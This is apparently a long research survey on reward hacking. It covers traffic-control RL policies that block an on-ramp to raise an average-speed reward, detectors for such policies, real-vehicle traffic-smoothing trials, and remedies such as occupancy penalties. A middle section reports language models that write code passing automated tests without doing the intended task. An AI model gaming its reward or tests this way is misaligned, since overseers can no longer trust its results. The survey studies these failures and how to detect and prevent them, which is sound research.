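Pan and colleagues sorted their faulty rewards into three kinds. With misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. With an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed in place of commute time. With an error of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. They tried four faulty rewards in traffic:

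| Fault in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true objective get worse as models grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Underpenalising acceleration may have been harmless because the policy had little to gain from driving roughly. Hard braking sets off stop-and-go waves, which lengthen commutes, so a policy that keeps traffic moving has to drive fairly smoothly anyway. But a car that changes lanes can save itself time while forcing the cars behind it to brake, so a reward that penalises lane changes too lightly leaves a conflict between what benefits the car and what benefits everyone else.

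If the reward measures speed only near the merge, a policy can make cars wait elsewhere without lowering its reward. Similarly, a speed figure for the motorway alone leaves out the queue on the ramp.

Across the four settings, misweighting lowered the true objective in one of four cases, ontological errors did so in three of four, and so did the only scope error. This fits the intuition that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighing the right things slightly wrongly, but nine cases are too few to establish it. The researchers also chose both the faults and their severity, which matters because a small enough penalty on any harm is equivalent to leaving it out.

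### Why average speed rises when the ramp stops

The ramp-blocking policy arose in the merge experiment when the reward used average speed instead of commute time. Some invented but plausible numbers show why blocking the ramp increases that reward. Suppose there are ten cars on the main road and two on the ramp, each with 600 m to drive. The main-road traffic has to slow down a little if the ramp cars merge, but not if they stop. A stopped car never finishes its trip, so its trip time has to be set by convention, here at 300 seconds.

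| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ten main-road cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the two ramp cars | 12 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed** | **22 m/s** | **25 m/s** |
| Trip time on the main road | 25 s | 20 s |
| Trip time from the ramp | 50 s | 300 s |
| **Average trip time** | **29 s** | **67 s** |

The average speed improves by 14% and the average trip time more than doubles. For *n* cars that each drive a distance *L* at a steady speed *v*ᵢ, the two averages are

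$$\text{average speed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad \text{average trip time} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L}{v_i} = \frac{L}{H}$$

where *H* is the harmonic mean of the speeds, the number of cars divided by the sum of 1/*v*ᵢ. When the ramp cars merge, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 22 m/s and the harmonic mean is 20.6, so it hardly matters which one a designer uses. When they stop, the arithmetic mean goes up to 25 m/s. The harmonic mean drops to 9 m/s, even if each stopped car counts as moving at 2 m/s, the speed that would take it 600 m in 300 seconds. With a true speed of zero, the harmonic mean would be zero and the average trip time infinite.

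Speeding up a slow car saves much more time than speeding up a fast one by the same amount, but the arithmetic mean of their speeds counts both gains equally. Over 600 m, a car that goes from 24 to 25 m/s saves one second, while a car that slows from 12 to 11 m/s loses four and a half. Stopping the two ramp cars takes 24 m/s off the sum of the speeds, so it raises the average if each of the ten main-road cars gains more than 2.4 m/s. It still increases total trip time, because the two ramp cars lose 500 seconds, and the ten main-road cars would together save only 250 even if they could cover their 600 m instantly.

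Blocking the ramp becomes ramp metering when the hold is short enough to reduce the average trip time. If the ramp cars took 75 seconds in total and the main road stayed at 30 m/s, the average trip time would be the same as with ordinary merging, and a shorter hold would make it lower. This estimate is optimistic, because the main road would have to slow down a little when the ramp cars joined. A policy can reasonably make cars wait, but average speed takes no account of how long they wait, and the reward never makes it worthwhile to let them go.

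For the same reason, how bad the result looks depends on how long the simulation runs. If each stopped car were counted as taking 600 seconds, the average trip would take 117 seconds instead of 67, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues varied how capable the policies were mainly by changing the size of the networks. Depending on the setting, the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In the merge, small networks learned to join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. As the networks got bigger, they collected more reward, but past a certain size their score on the true objective fell sharply.

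Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, meaning a threshold at which behaviour changes qualitatively, as when water freezes. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from tests of small models, because models below the threshold do drive well and their results don't show how a larger model will behave.

The shape of the reward may explain why the change is sudden. If the two ramp cars in the example crawl onto the highway at 6 m/s and force the main road down to 20 m/s, the average speed is 17.7 m/s, lower than with brisk merging (22 m/s) or no merging (25 m/s). A policy that merges well therefore loses reward at first if it starts to slow down on the ramp. The reward has two peaks with a dip between them, and a policy will usually be on one or the other. A larger network may be better at getting across the dip, or at representing a rule that treats a car on the ramp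 differently from the same car on the highway. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also kept the size fixed and varied how finely the policy could control acceleration. They did this by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a set step. With a step of 1 m/s², for example, a choice of 0.6 becomes 1. Finer steps led to higher reward and worse performance on the true objective, as larger networks had. They also tested longer training and better observations, but in the Atari game and the pandemic simulation, not in traffic.

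In the merge, the small, limited policies produced acceptable traffic, and improving the training without changing the reward would have made traffic worse. On the simulated I-696, by contrast, more capability would have helped, because Cui and colleagues had a sound reward but training too weak to make use of it.

### Whether the two measures were correlated

Pan and colleagues tested whether the faulty rewards were poorly correlated with the true objective, as they would be if average speed had little to do with commute time. For each reward, they took two versions of a policy, one from the first 1% of training and the one that collected the most reward, and measured the correlation over 30 runs of each. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, and lower for the fully trained version than for the early one. They concluded that reward hacking can happen even when the proxy reward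 is well correlated with the true objective.

The ramp-blocking case, the paper's most quoted example, was the only one in which the correlation was negative. It is therefore poor evidence for the claim that well-correlated proxies fail, at least by the paper's own measure. The support for that claim comes from the other cases.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies* found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes in the same merge. It uses average speed there as an example of a reasonable proxy that breaks down under optimisation. The researchers sampled individual moments from a policy trained to imitate human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues compared totals over whole runs of policies trained on the faulty reward.

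Both results can be right, because a correlation depends on the driving it is measured over as well as on the two formulas. For example, suppose all cars drive at 18, 20 and 22 m/s respectively in three runs of ordinary traffic. Their trips over 600 m take 33, 30 and 27 seconds, so speed and short trips are almost perfectly correlated. Adding the run with the blocked ramp, which has an average speed of 25 m/s and an average trip of 67 seconds, reverses the sign of the correlation, which is −0.76 over the four runs.

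The problem therefore can't show up in records of ordinary traffic, but it would show up in the trained policy's own runs if someone measured commute times there. Anyone who can measure those times could judge the policy by them directly.

### Trying to spot bad policies

In a real city, the true objective may be expensive to measure or known only long afterwards. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could pick out bad policies without measuring it, by comparing each one with a trusted policy that people had already checked. The trusted policy only had to be acceptable, and they chose a small or medium-sized network because those had mostly behaved well.

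Each detector ran the trusted policy and an unknown one, and measured how differently they acted at each step. One of the measures was the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of action probabilities *P* and *Q* is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2}$$

The distance between two policies is 0 if they act identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If one policy brakes 20% of the time, the other brakes 80% of the time, and both otherwise accelerate, the distance is 0.45. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, works on the same principle. The detector then reduced the distances from a whole run to one score, either their average or their range, and treated high scores as suspicious.

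For the ramp-blocking case there were 23 policies, 7 of them problematic. The detectors' results are the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence | 52.7% |
| Average Hellinger distance | 55.4% |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 71.4% |

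Seven problematic and 16 acceptable policies make 112 pairs, of which the three detectors ranked 59, 62 and 80 correctly. Even the best result, 71.4%, is weak evidence that the detector works, because a detector that assigned scores at random would do at least as well about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three would do so is higher. On the other three traffic tasks the best results were between 74.6% and 88.9%, but each detector fell below 60% on at least one benchmark task.

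The detectors had trouble detecting a car parked on a ramp, though a person watching the simulation would have seen the problem in seconds. Part of the reason may be that the detectors compared the cars' accelerations rather than their positions. A stationary car and a car cruising at 100 km/h both have zero acceleration. Averaging may also have diluted the evidence if a policy drove normally for most of the run or with most of its cars, which would explain why the range did better.

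The test was also easier than a real one in some respects. A single author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the others'. The benchmark then left out the ambiguous policies, which are the ones a city would most need help judging.

Later researchers mostly applied the idea to programs that write code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for outliers, and shows the detector a group of attempts at the same task instead of one at a time. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines several detectors, each built for one type of reward hacking. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 80.0%, or 10.4 to 14.7 percentage points better than general anomaly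 detection. This score can't be compared directly with the percentages above, which use a different scale. Someone also has to anticipate each type of failure before a specialised detector can be built for it. By October 2026, *RH-Detect* (2026) had merged eleven public collections of examples, with 92,761 entries in total, because each had used its own labels and test procedure.

### Reruns of the merge

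Two other groups have trained policies on the same merge with average speed as the reward. The automated vehicles blocked the on-ramp for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and also in *Correlated Proxies*, which gives the numbers as the median of five training runs:

| Policy | True reward (thousands; closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the average-speed reward | −57.38 |
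| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The policy trained on speed did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The standard deviation across the five runs was only 3.53, so all of them must have failed badly. The policies had started out as imitations of human driving, so they could already merge acceptably before this training made them worse. The same algorithm did better than the human drivers when it was trained on the true reward, so neither the road nor the training method prevented a good result.

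These reruns make it unlikely that the ramp-blocking was an accident of one training run, but they are not fully independent, because both use Pan and colleagues' simulated road and settings. *Correlated Proxies* also tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur. That was sensible for a study of remedies, but it means that five failures out of five are little evidence of how often reward hacking would occur without that tuning. The blocked roundabout entrance and Cui and colleagues' merge, where policies trained on speed kept cars out by other means, are better evidence that the problem isn't peculiar to this road.

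Neither rerun tests the new claim in the 2022 result, that policies merge properly below a sharp threshold in network size. *Correlated Proxies* used a single network size for traffic, four layers of 512 units (roughly 800,000 parameters), and trained it for 10 million simulated steps. A policy of that size blocks the ramp. The evidence for the threshold and its location still comes only from the original experiment.

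### Whether capability makes it worse

More recent evidence on capability, from language models that write code, is mixed. The reward in these experiments is typically based on automatic tests, and a model can hack it by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the intended task.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the idea of a threshold. In more than one model family, visible reward hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict, when asked, what the automatic evaluator would accept and how it could be exploited. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking without removing the ability, so good behaviour didn't show that a model was unable to cheat.

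*SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse trend. It gave coding agents one set of tests to work with, kept another hidden, and measured reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests because they had more often built what was specified. The gap therefore shrank as general ability rose, though it didn't reach zero even for the strongest models.

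*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) helps to reconcile these. It follows models that hack at first, then start solving problems properly, and in some cases return to hacking. On easier problems, the model that solved more correctly did not return to hacking, while one with a lower success rate did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Capability seems to help a model both to find the exploit and to earn the reward without it.

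The second effect can only help if honest work scores as high as cheating. In *SpecBench*, a program that meets the specification also passes the visible tests, so a strong enough model has nothing to gain from a shortcut. In the worked example, however, good merging gives an average speed of 22 m/s and blocking the ramp gives 25. A more skilful driver might merge at 23 or 24, but blocking the ramp still scores higher as long as the main road has to slow down at all for the ramp cars and has enough cars on it. Under that reward, a perfect optimiser would leave the two cars on the ramp.

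## Smoothing highway traffic with real vehicles, 2018 to 2026

Researchers testing specially controlled cars on real roads have mostly tried to smooth traffic and reduce fuel use, not increase speed. These goals are sensible because repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel and makes driving less safe. But they don't ensure that traffic moves at a reasonable speed, since stopped traffic is perfectly smooth and a slow car can use very little fuel.

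### How waves form, and how one car can damp them

In dense traffic, a stop-and-go wave can start when a driver gets slightly too close to the car ahead and touches the brakes. The next driver reacts a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and brakes a little harder. Each driver behind brakes harder still, until one stops. Cars then leave the front of the stopped group while others join the back, so the wave moves backwards. In light traffic, the gaps between cars absorb the disturbance.

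A single car can interrupt stop-and-go traffic by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between 10 m/s for 20 seconds and 2 m/s for 20 seconds. A car behind it that holds a steady 6 m/s covers the same distance in each 40-second cycle. The gap between them grows by 80 m in each fast spell and shrinks by 80 m in each slow one, and the drivers further back have no reason to brake. If the steady speed is too high, the car catches up with the one in front and has to brake, and if it is too low, the gap keeps growing and everyone behind loses time.

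### The ring-road experiments

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, tested the idea with real cars on a 260 m ring. In Experiment A, one of the 21 cars could run a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, which holds a set speed unless the car ahead is too close. A wave appeared after 79 seconds of human driving. The researchers then switched the rule on and tried several set speeds:

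| Stage of Experiment A | Fuel (litres/100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving with waves | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Set speed 6.5 m/s | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Set speed 7.0 m/s | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Set speed 7.5 m/s | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Set speed 8.0 m/s | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Set speed 7.5 m/s again | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
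| Human driving again | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At its best setting, one controlled car among 21 cut the whole group's fuel use by over 42%, nearly eliminated hard braking and raised throughput by 14%. When set to 6.5 m/s, it cut fuel use by 27%, but throughput was slightly lower than with the waves. Someone who looked only at fuel would have approved both settings. Throughput was highest after the human driver took over again, but fuel use was then 23% higher than in the best controlled stage.

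The 14% gain is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best stage of a single run. When the researchers returned to 7.5 m/s, throughput was only 6% higher than with the original waves.

In Experiment B, a trained human driver followed a similar rule, with an observer supplying the target speed. Fuel use fell by 22% and throughput rose by 10%. Experiment C used 22 cars and a different rule, in which the controlled car calculated its own target speed by averaging its speed over the previous 38 seconds. Fuel use fell by 28%, but throughput also fell, by 2.5%. The rule improved on the wave but did not restore the smooth traffic that came before it. Before the wave appeared, human drivers had achieved 2,160 vehicles/h using 17.7 litres/100 km, compared with 1,711 vehicles/h using 20.9 litres/100 km when the rule was in use.

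The comparison also depends on how the other drivers behaved. Stern and colleagues asked them to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. This instruction may have made the waves stronger than in ordinary driving. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, put the number of waves in such ring experiments at about seven per mile, roughly ten times what is typical on real roads.

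### Slow traffic that scores well

A common measure of smoothness is the range of speeds, the fastest car's speed minus the slowest car's. It is zero whether every car is travelling at 100 km/h or parked. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* that holding all vehicles still would smooth out any waves but "defeat the purpose of traffic".

They simulated 30 cars on a 314 m ring, using a model of human driving fitted to an earlier experiment with real cars. One car's preferred speed was under their control, and they ran 100 simulations at each value. Three kinds of traffic appeared:

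- Above about 6.3 m/s, the controlled car drove much like the others and the waves persisted.
- Between about 2.5 and 6.3 m/s, the waves broke up. Traffic was fastest and smoothest near the top of this range.
- Below about 2.5 m/s came what Shen and colleagues call suppressed flow. Speeds varied little because nobody could go much faster than the controlled car.

At this density, traffic moving at a steady 6.3 m/s has a flow of about 2,170 vehicles/h, and traffic moving at a steady 2.5 m/s has a flow of about 860. The range of speeds can be small in both cases.

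Shen and colleagues therefore scored each setting by average speed minus ω times the range of speeds, where ω is the weight given to smoothness. For most values of ω, the best setting stayed close to 6.3 m/s, because speed and smoothness both peaked there. But a standstill always scores zero, so if ω is large enough that every moving pattern scores below zero, the best choice is to stop. In the simulation, the optimum jumped to zero at very high ω.

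A slow controlled car can also be good for everyone else. Wang, Nick Zinat Matin and Delle Monache (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition*, trained one automated car in a simulation that treats the surrounding traffic as a fluid. The car acts as a moving bottleneck that other traffic can pass at a reduced rate. Its reward combined the lowest flow anywhere on the road, its own speed, and a penalty for variation in speed along the road. These are the changes from no control, calculated from their results:

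| Weights (lowest flow, own speed, smoothness) | Automated car's speed | Average traffic speed | Average flow | Speed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −26% | +18% | +16% | −65% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −19% | +26% | +18% | −52% |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | −37% | +12% | +14% | −74% |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | −10% | −26% | −10% | −22% |

The first row is the case Wang and colleagues describe in their text, where they round the changes in speed to −27% and +17%. (They also give the fall in speed variation as 35%, but their table implies 65%.) The automated car slowed down before it reached the wave, which left a stretch of light traffic that absorbed the wave. This would have counted as a failure if judged by the car's own speed.

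The last row shows the opposite. Traffic was 22% smoother than with no control, but everyone was slower and fewer vehicles got through, even though 90% of this policy's weight was on flow. Its reward used the lowest flow on the road, while the table gives the average, so it is unclear from the results whether the policy exploited that difference or simply trained badly.

### The reward for Interstate 24

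The largest road test of traffic smoothing took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It was run by CIRCLES, a consortium of universities working with car manufacturers. For this highway, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that sets a car's acceleration. In each simulation, a lead car replayed a recorded drive on I-24, followed by one controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers. The reward at each step was

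$$r_t = -c_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{i,t}\;-\;c_2\,a_t^2\;-\;c_3\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[h_t\notin[h_{\min},h_{\max}]\right]\;-\;c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

with weights of 0.06, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.005.

The first term is the average rate at which the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it use energy. Lichtlé and colleagues wanted to minimise traffic's overall energy use, but rewards that arrive rarely are hard to learn from, so they used a quantity available at every step. Because the average includes the cars behind, saving the controlled car's fuel does little to improve it if that makes those cars use more.

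The second term penalises the square of the controlled car's acceleration *a*, both for passenger comfort and as a further proxy for energy use. Braking at 3 m/s² is penalised 36 times as heavily as braking at 0.5 m/s².

Lichtlé and colleagues recognised that a car could do well on both terms by stopping, or by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap. The third term therefore applies a penalty of 0.6 whenever the gap *h* is outside a permitted range. The lower limit depends on both cars' speeds, and is 30 m when both are travelling at 30 m/s. The upper limit is 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. The fourth term discourages large gaps within the permitted range by penalising the time the car would need to cover the gap at its current speed *v*, but only when the gap exceeds 10 m and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s. The original Flow reward penalised only short gaps.

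Separate software also overrides the policy when the gap is outside the permitted range, braking hard if it is too short and accelerating if it is too long. If the controlled car stopped to save fuel while the car ahead drove off at 10 m/s, the gap would reach 120 m within about 12 seconds and the software would make the car move. So the policy can't keep a long gap indefinitely, even if the fuel savings outweigh the penalty.

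No term rewards throughput, and long gaps reduce it. Twenty-five cars that need 30 m of road each take up 750 m. If one of them leaves an extra 90 m, they take up 840 m, and at the same speed the flow is 11% lower. In their simulations of 200 vehicles, Lichtlé and colleagues found that raising the maximum gap saved more energy but usually reduced throughput. On the recorded drive with the most waves, with 4% of cars controlled and lane changes allowed, average miles per gallon rose by 15.4%, which means about 13% less fuel per mile, while throughput fell by 5%.

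Smoothing traffic doesn't always reduce throughput. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a Californian freeway with a low speed limit at its far end. Controlling 10% of the cars cut fuel use by 25% with no loss of throughput. The slow section probably limited the flow anyway, so a car lost nothing by approaching it gently and reaching it later.

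### Choosing the policy that went on the road

CIRCLES deployed a different learned policy in November 2022. It adjusted the settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and following distance, and did not command accelerations directly. Jang and colleagues say the two designs overlapped considerably and describe the reward as based on miles per gallon.

Miles per gallon is a better target than fuel per second, because a stationary car with its engine running gets zero miles per gallon. But it can still favour slow driving. Jang and colleagues tested several policies in simulation with 4% of cars controlled, including one meant for low speeds. These are the results with one of the two speed planners they tried:

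| Simulated traffic | Drivers | Miles per gallon | Vehicles per hour | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | Humans only | 36.9 | 2,136 | 71.9 |
| Free flow | Low-speed policy | 49.2 | 2,187 | 52.1 |
| Free flow | Deployed combination | 36.8 | 2,171 | 72.1 |
| Wave | Humans only | 37.9 | 2,039 | 40.1 |
| Wave | Low-speed policy | 46.5 | 2,080 | 39.5 |
| Wave | Deployed combination | 46.0 | 2,073 | 39.3 |
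| Bottleneck | Humans only | 33.6 | 525 | 11.6 |
| Bottleneck | Low-speed policy | 36.0 | 602 | 12.7 |
| Bottleneck | Deployed combination | 34.6 | 602 | 12.7 |

The low-speed policy had little to smooth in free-flowing traffic, but it still cut fuel use per mile by 25% by slowing everyone from 72 to 52 mph. At the lower speed, a ten-mile trip took about 11.5 minutes instead of 8.3. With the other speed planner, the fuel saving was 29% and speed fell by 34%. Throughput rose slightly in both cases, so the low-speed policy would have looked like a clear success if it had been judged only on fuel and throughput, without speed.

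The deployed version combined the low-speed policy with one for high speeds. In free flow it matched the high-speed policy and saved no fuel. In the wave it cut fuel per mile by about 17% and slowed traffic by only 2%. The solution was therefore mainly to restrict when the fuel-saving policy could act.

### One hundred cars in rush-hour traffic

In the November 2022 test, 100 vehicles drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours over five days. Each vehicle drove about two hours per day on average, and the average speed was 22 mph. Human drivers steered while software controlled the speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a control system with two layers. A central planner sent each vehicle a target speed over the mobile network, and software in the vehicle combined that target with the vehicle's sensor readings.

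Jang and colleagues report that the planner's main data feed gave only speeds averaged across all lanes over stretches of 500–800 m, and that the data arrived about three minutes late. A wave moving backwards at 15 km/h travels about 750 m in that time.

Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras tracked the vehicles in every lane. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used these recordings to study one of the 100 cars as it went through one wave on the morning of 16 November. This car used a hand-designed rule, not a learned policy. In its lane, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 m ahead and 52% lower, at 9.4 m²/s², among cars up to 400 m behind. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued throughout the same stretch.

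The effect faded with distance, and speeds began to oscillate again about 600 m behind the car. Over the 1,400 m behind it, speed variance was 5% higher than over the same distance ahead. Hayat and colleagues expected 1–3% of vehicles to be controlled. At 40 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, controlled cars in the same lane would be 0.8 to 2.5 km apart, so a 600 m effect would cover roughly a quarter to three quarters of the lane.

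Long gaps also caused a problem on the road that a simulation with perfect sensors would miss. On hills and curves, the radar could stop detecting the car ahead. The software could then underestimate the speed of traffic and slow the car down until it was too far behind for the radar to detect the car ahead again. Hayat and colleagues fixed this by making the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap whenever the signal was missing, so that the car sped up.

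Hayat and colleagues' result is good evidence that a steady car can damp a wave in real traffic, but it comes from one car and one wave. The cars ahead and behind were in different parts of the wave, so the controlled car may not have caused all of the difference between them. The comparison lane makes this less likely, though traffic there may have differed in other ways. They give no results for throughput, fuel or trip time, and lower variance could also mean that traffic was simply slower.

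Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work lists a 12–16% CO₂ reduction for the learned policies, based on the I-24 field data. This figure is an estimate that depends on an energy model, not a measurement of fuel burned. Before the large test, CIRCLES tried four cars with learned policies on the same highway, but the 11% energy saving it reported for them came from simulation.

Five days of driving could not easily have shown whether the fleet changed throughput. Traffic on I-24 varies a lot from day to day, and so few controlled vehicles would probably have only a small effect on total flow. The fleet also used several control rules, so a change in overall traffic would be hard to attribute to any one of them. The Twin Cities ramp-meter shutdown, by comparison, lasted for weeks and changed a whole network at once.

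### How much fuel smoothing could save

In March 2026, Ji and colleagues estimated how much CO₂ perfect smoothing could save on the same highway. They used camera data from 40 weekday mornings between May and July 2024. From the measured speeds they reconstructed more than 500,000 trips, and for each one they calculated a smoother version that solves

$$\min_x\ \sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad x_k^{\text{real}}-\delta\ \le\ x_k\ \le\ x_k^{\text{real}}$$

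Here *x* is the car's position at each moment, *v* its speed, *a* its acceleration and *v̄* its average speed over the trip. The constant λ sets the weight given to smooth acceleration. The smoother car can never be ahead of the real one, or more than δ behind it. It also has to start and finish at the same places and times, so it can't save fuel by taking longer, which is the shortcut the low-speed policy took.

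With δ set at 0.1 mile (161 m), estimated CO₂ emissions from passenger cars fell by 9.80% to 14.08%, depending on the lane. Nitrogen oxides fell by 29–36%. For lorries, CO₂ fell by about 26–32%.

The cap on the gap matters because smoothing some waves takes a large gap. In the earlier example, the gap only had to vary by 80 m. If the car ahead alternates between 20 m/s and 4 m/s for 30 seconds each, a car holding the average speed needs the gap to vary by 240 m. Other drivers tend to move into a space that large, which uses up the buffer, and impatient drivers behind may follow too closely. Ji and colleagues report that both happened in earlier field experiments. Previous estimates of the possible CO₂ savings, some as high as 35%, mostly assumed that cars could keep whatever gap they needed.

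The estimates are not very sensitive to the cap. In one example trip, doubling the cap to 0.2 miles raised the CO₂ saving only from 11.3% to 13.9%. A cap of 0.02 miles (32 m) still allowed savings of 6–11%, depending on the lane. Most of the benefit seems to come from slightly larger gaps, which drivers are more likely to tolerate.

Nobody has achieved these savings by driving this way. The calculation uses the whole trip, including what happens later, whereas a real car has to predict what the traffic ahead will do. It also smooths one trip at a time and assumes that nobody cuts in. But the combined saving might be larger if many cars drove smoothly at once, because they could prevent some waves from reaching the cars behind. The emissions estimates come from applying the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model to speeds already averaged over several vehicles.

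The potential also varied with the day's traffic, from about 2.5% to 17.5%. It was lowest on a day when an incident closed several lanes, causing slowdowns too long and deep to smooth with a gap of 161 m. The days with the highest potential had only light waves, and Ji and colleagues think part of the saving on those days came from smoother driving between the waves.

The 12–16% listed for the 2022 field data is slightly higher than the 10–14% potential, even though perfect foresight should be hard to beat with real cars. We can't tell from these figures how much of the potential the field test achieved, because they use different emission models and different days, and only the potential was calculated with a cap on the gap.

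Newer field evidence is sparse. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) is about learned policies that set speed limits on a real highway, which can influence traffic without special cars. Ji and colleagues mention many field experiments in autumn 2025 that prompted their study, but they don't report the results.

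## Limiting, correcting and rewriting the reward, 2024 to 2026

Lichtlé and colleagues foresaw that a car on Interstate 24 could save fuel by stopping or hanging back, so they added a penalty and an override to prevent this. Designers can't anticipate every loophole, and researchers have since tried more general remedies. Some keep the trained policy close to an acceptable existing one, some correct the reward using people's judgements of how the policy drives, and some build a reward from a written description of good traffic. The traffic tests of these remedies all use the simulated merge where Pan and colleagues' policy blocked the ramp.

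### A proxy that works until a policy optimises it

Researchers need a definition of reward hacking before they can prevent it in general. The definition should exclude cases where the goal itself was wrong, such as when a designer rewards long commutes and gets them, because no proxy failed. It also needs a threshold, because a mediocre policy hasn't necessarily exploited anything. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was so strict that only a rescaled copy of the true objective could qualify as an "unhackable" proxy.

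*Correlated Proxies* handles both difficulties with a reference policy. In the merge, this is a neural network that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. Let *R* be the true reward at a given moment and *R̃* the proxy. Standardise each by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there, and call the results *Z* and *Z̃*. The proxy is *r*-correlated if

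$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\tilde Z\,Z\right] = r > 0$$

where μ_ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure, the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action (with later moments discounted). A state is the traffic situation at one moment. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on an *r*-correlated proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does.

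Only the reference policy's driving counts towards *r*, so average speed qualifies as a reasonable proxy. The definition allows average speed and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy hardly ever reaches, so it is compatible with the negative correlation that Pan and colleagues found in policies trained on the faulty reward.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

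If the proxy is reliable only in familiar traffic, one remedy is to penalise a policy for leaving it. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the trained policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The left side is therefore the improvement on the true objective, in standard deviations, and the first term in the bracket is the improvement on the proxy. The second term depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which adds up the squared differences, each divided by the reference policy's share:

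$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

The proof uses *Z̃* − *rZ*, the part of the proxy that the true objective doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, this part has mean zero and variance 1 − *r*². A new policy can raise the mean only by spending more time in some situations and less in others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to the square root in the bound. Any gain in the proxy beyond that limit requires a gain in the true objective.

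Training therefore maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is σ_R̃ times √(1 − *r*²). The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty.

Developers who train language models commonly use a similar penalty, but it compares the actions two policies would choose rather than the states they reach. An invented example shows how this can fail on a road. Suppose a human-like driver has stopped on the ramp at the start of a 300-step simulation and has a 10% chance of moving off at each step, while a trained policy in the same position has a 0.1% chance. Their choices at any one step are 90% the same, but over the whole run the human-like driver stands still for about 10 steps (3% of the time) and the trained policy for about 259 (86%). Small differences in action, repeated at every step, can therefore produce very different traffic. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty on action differences,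 whatever its strength, can't in general guarantee an improvement over the reference policy.

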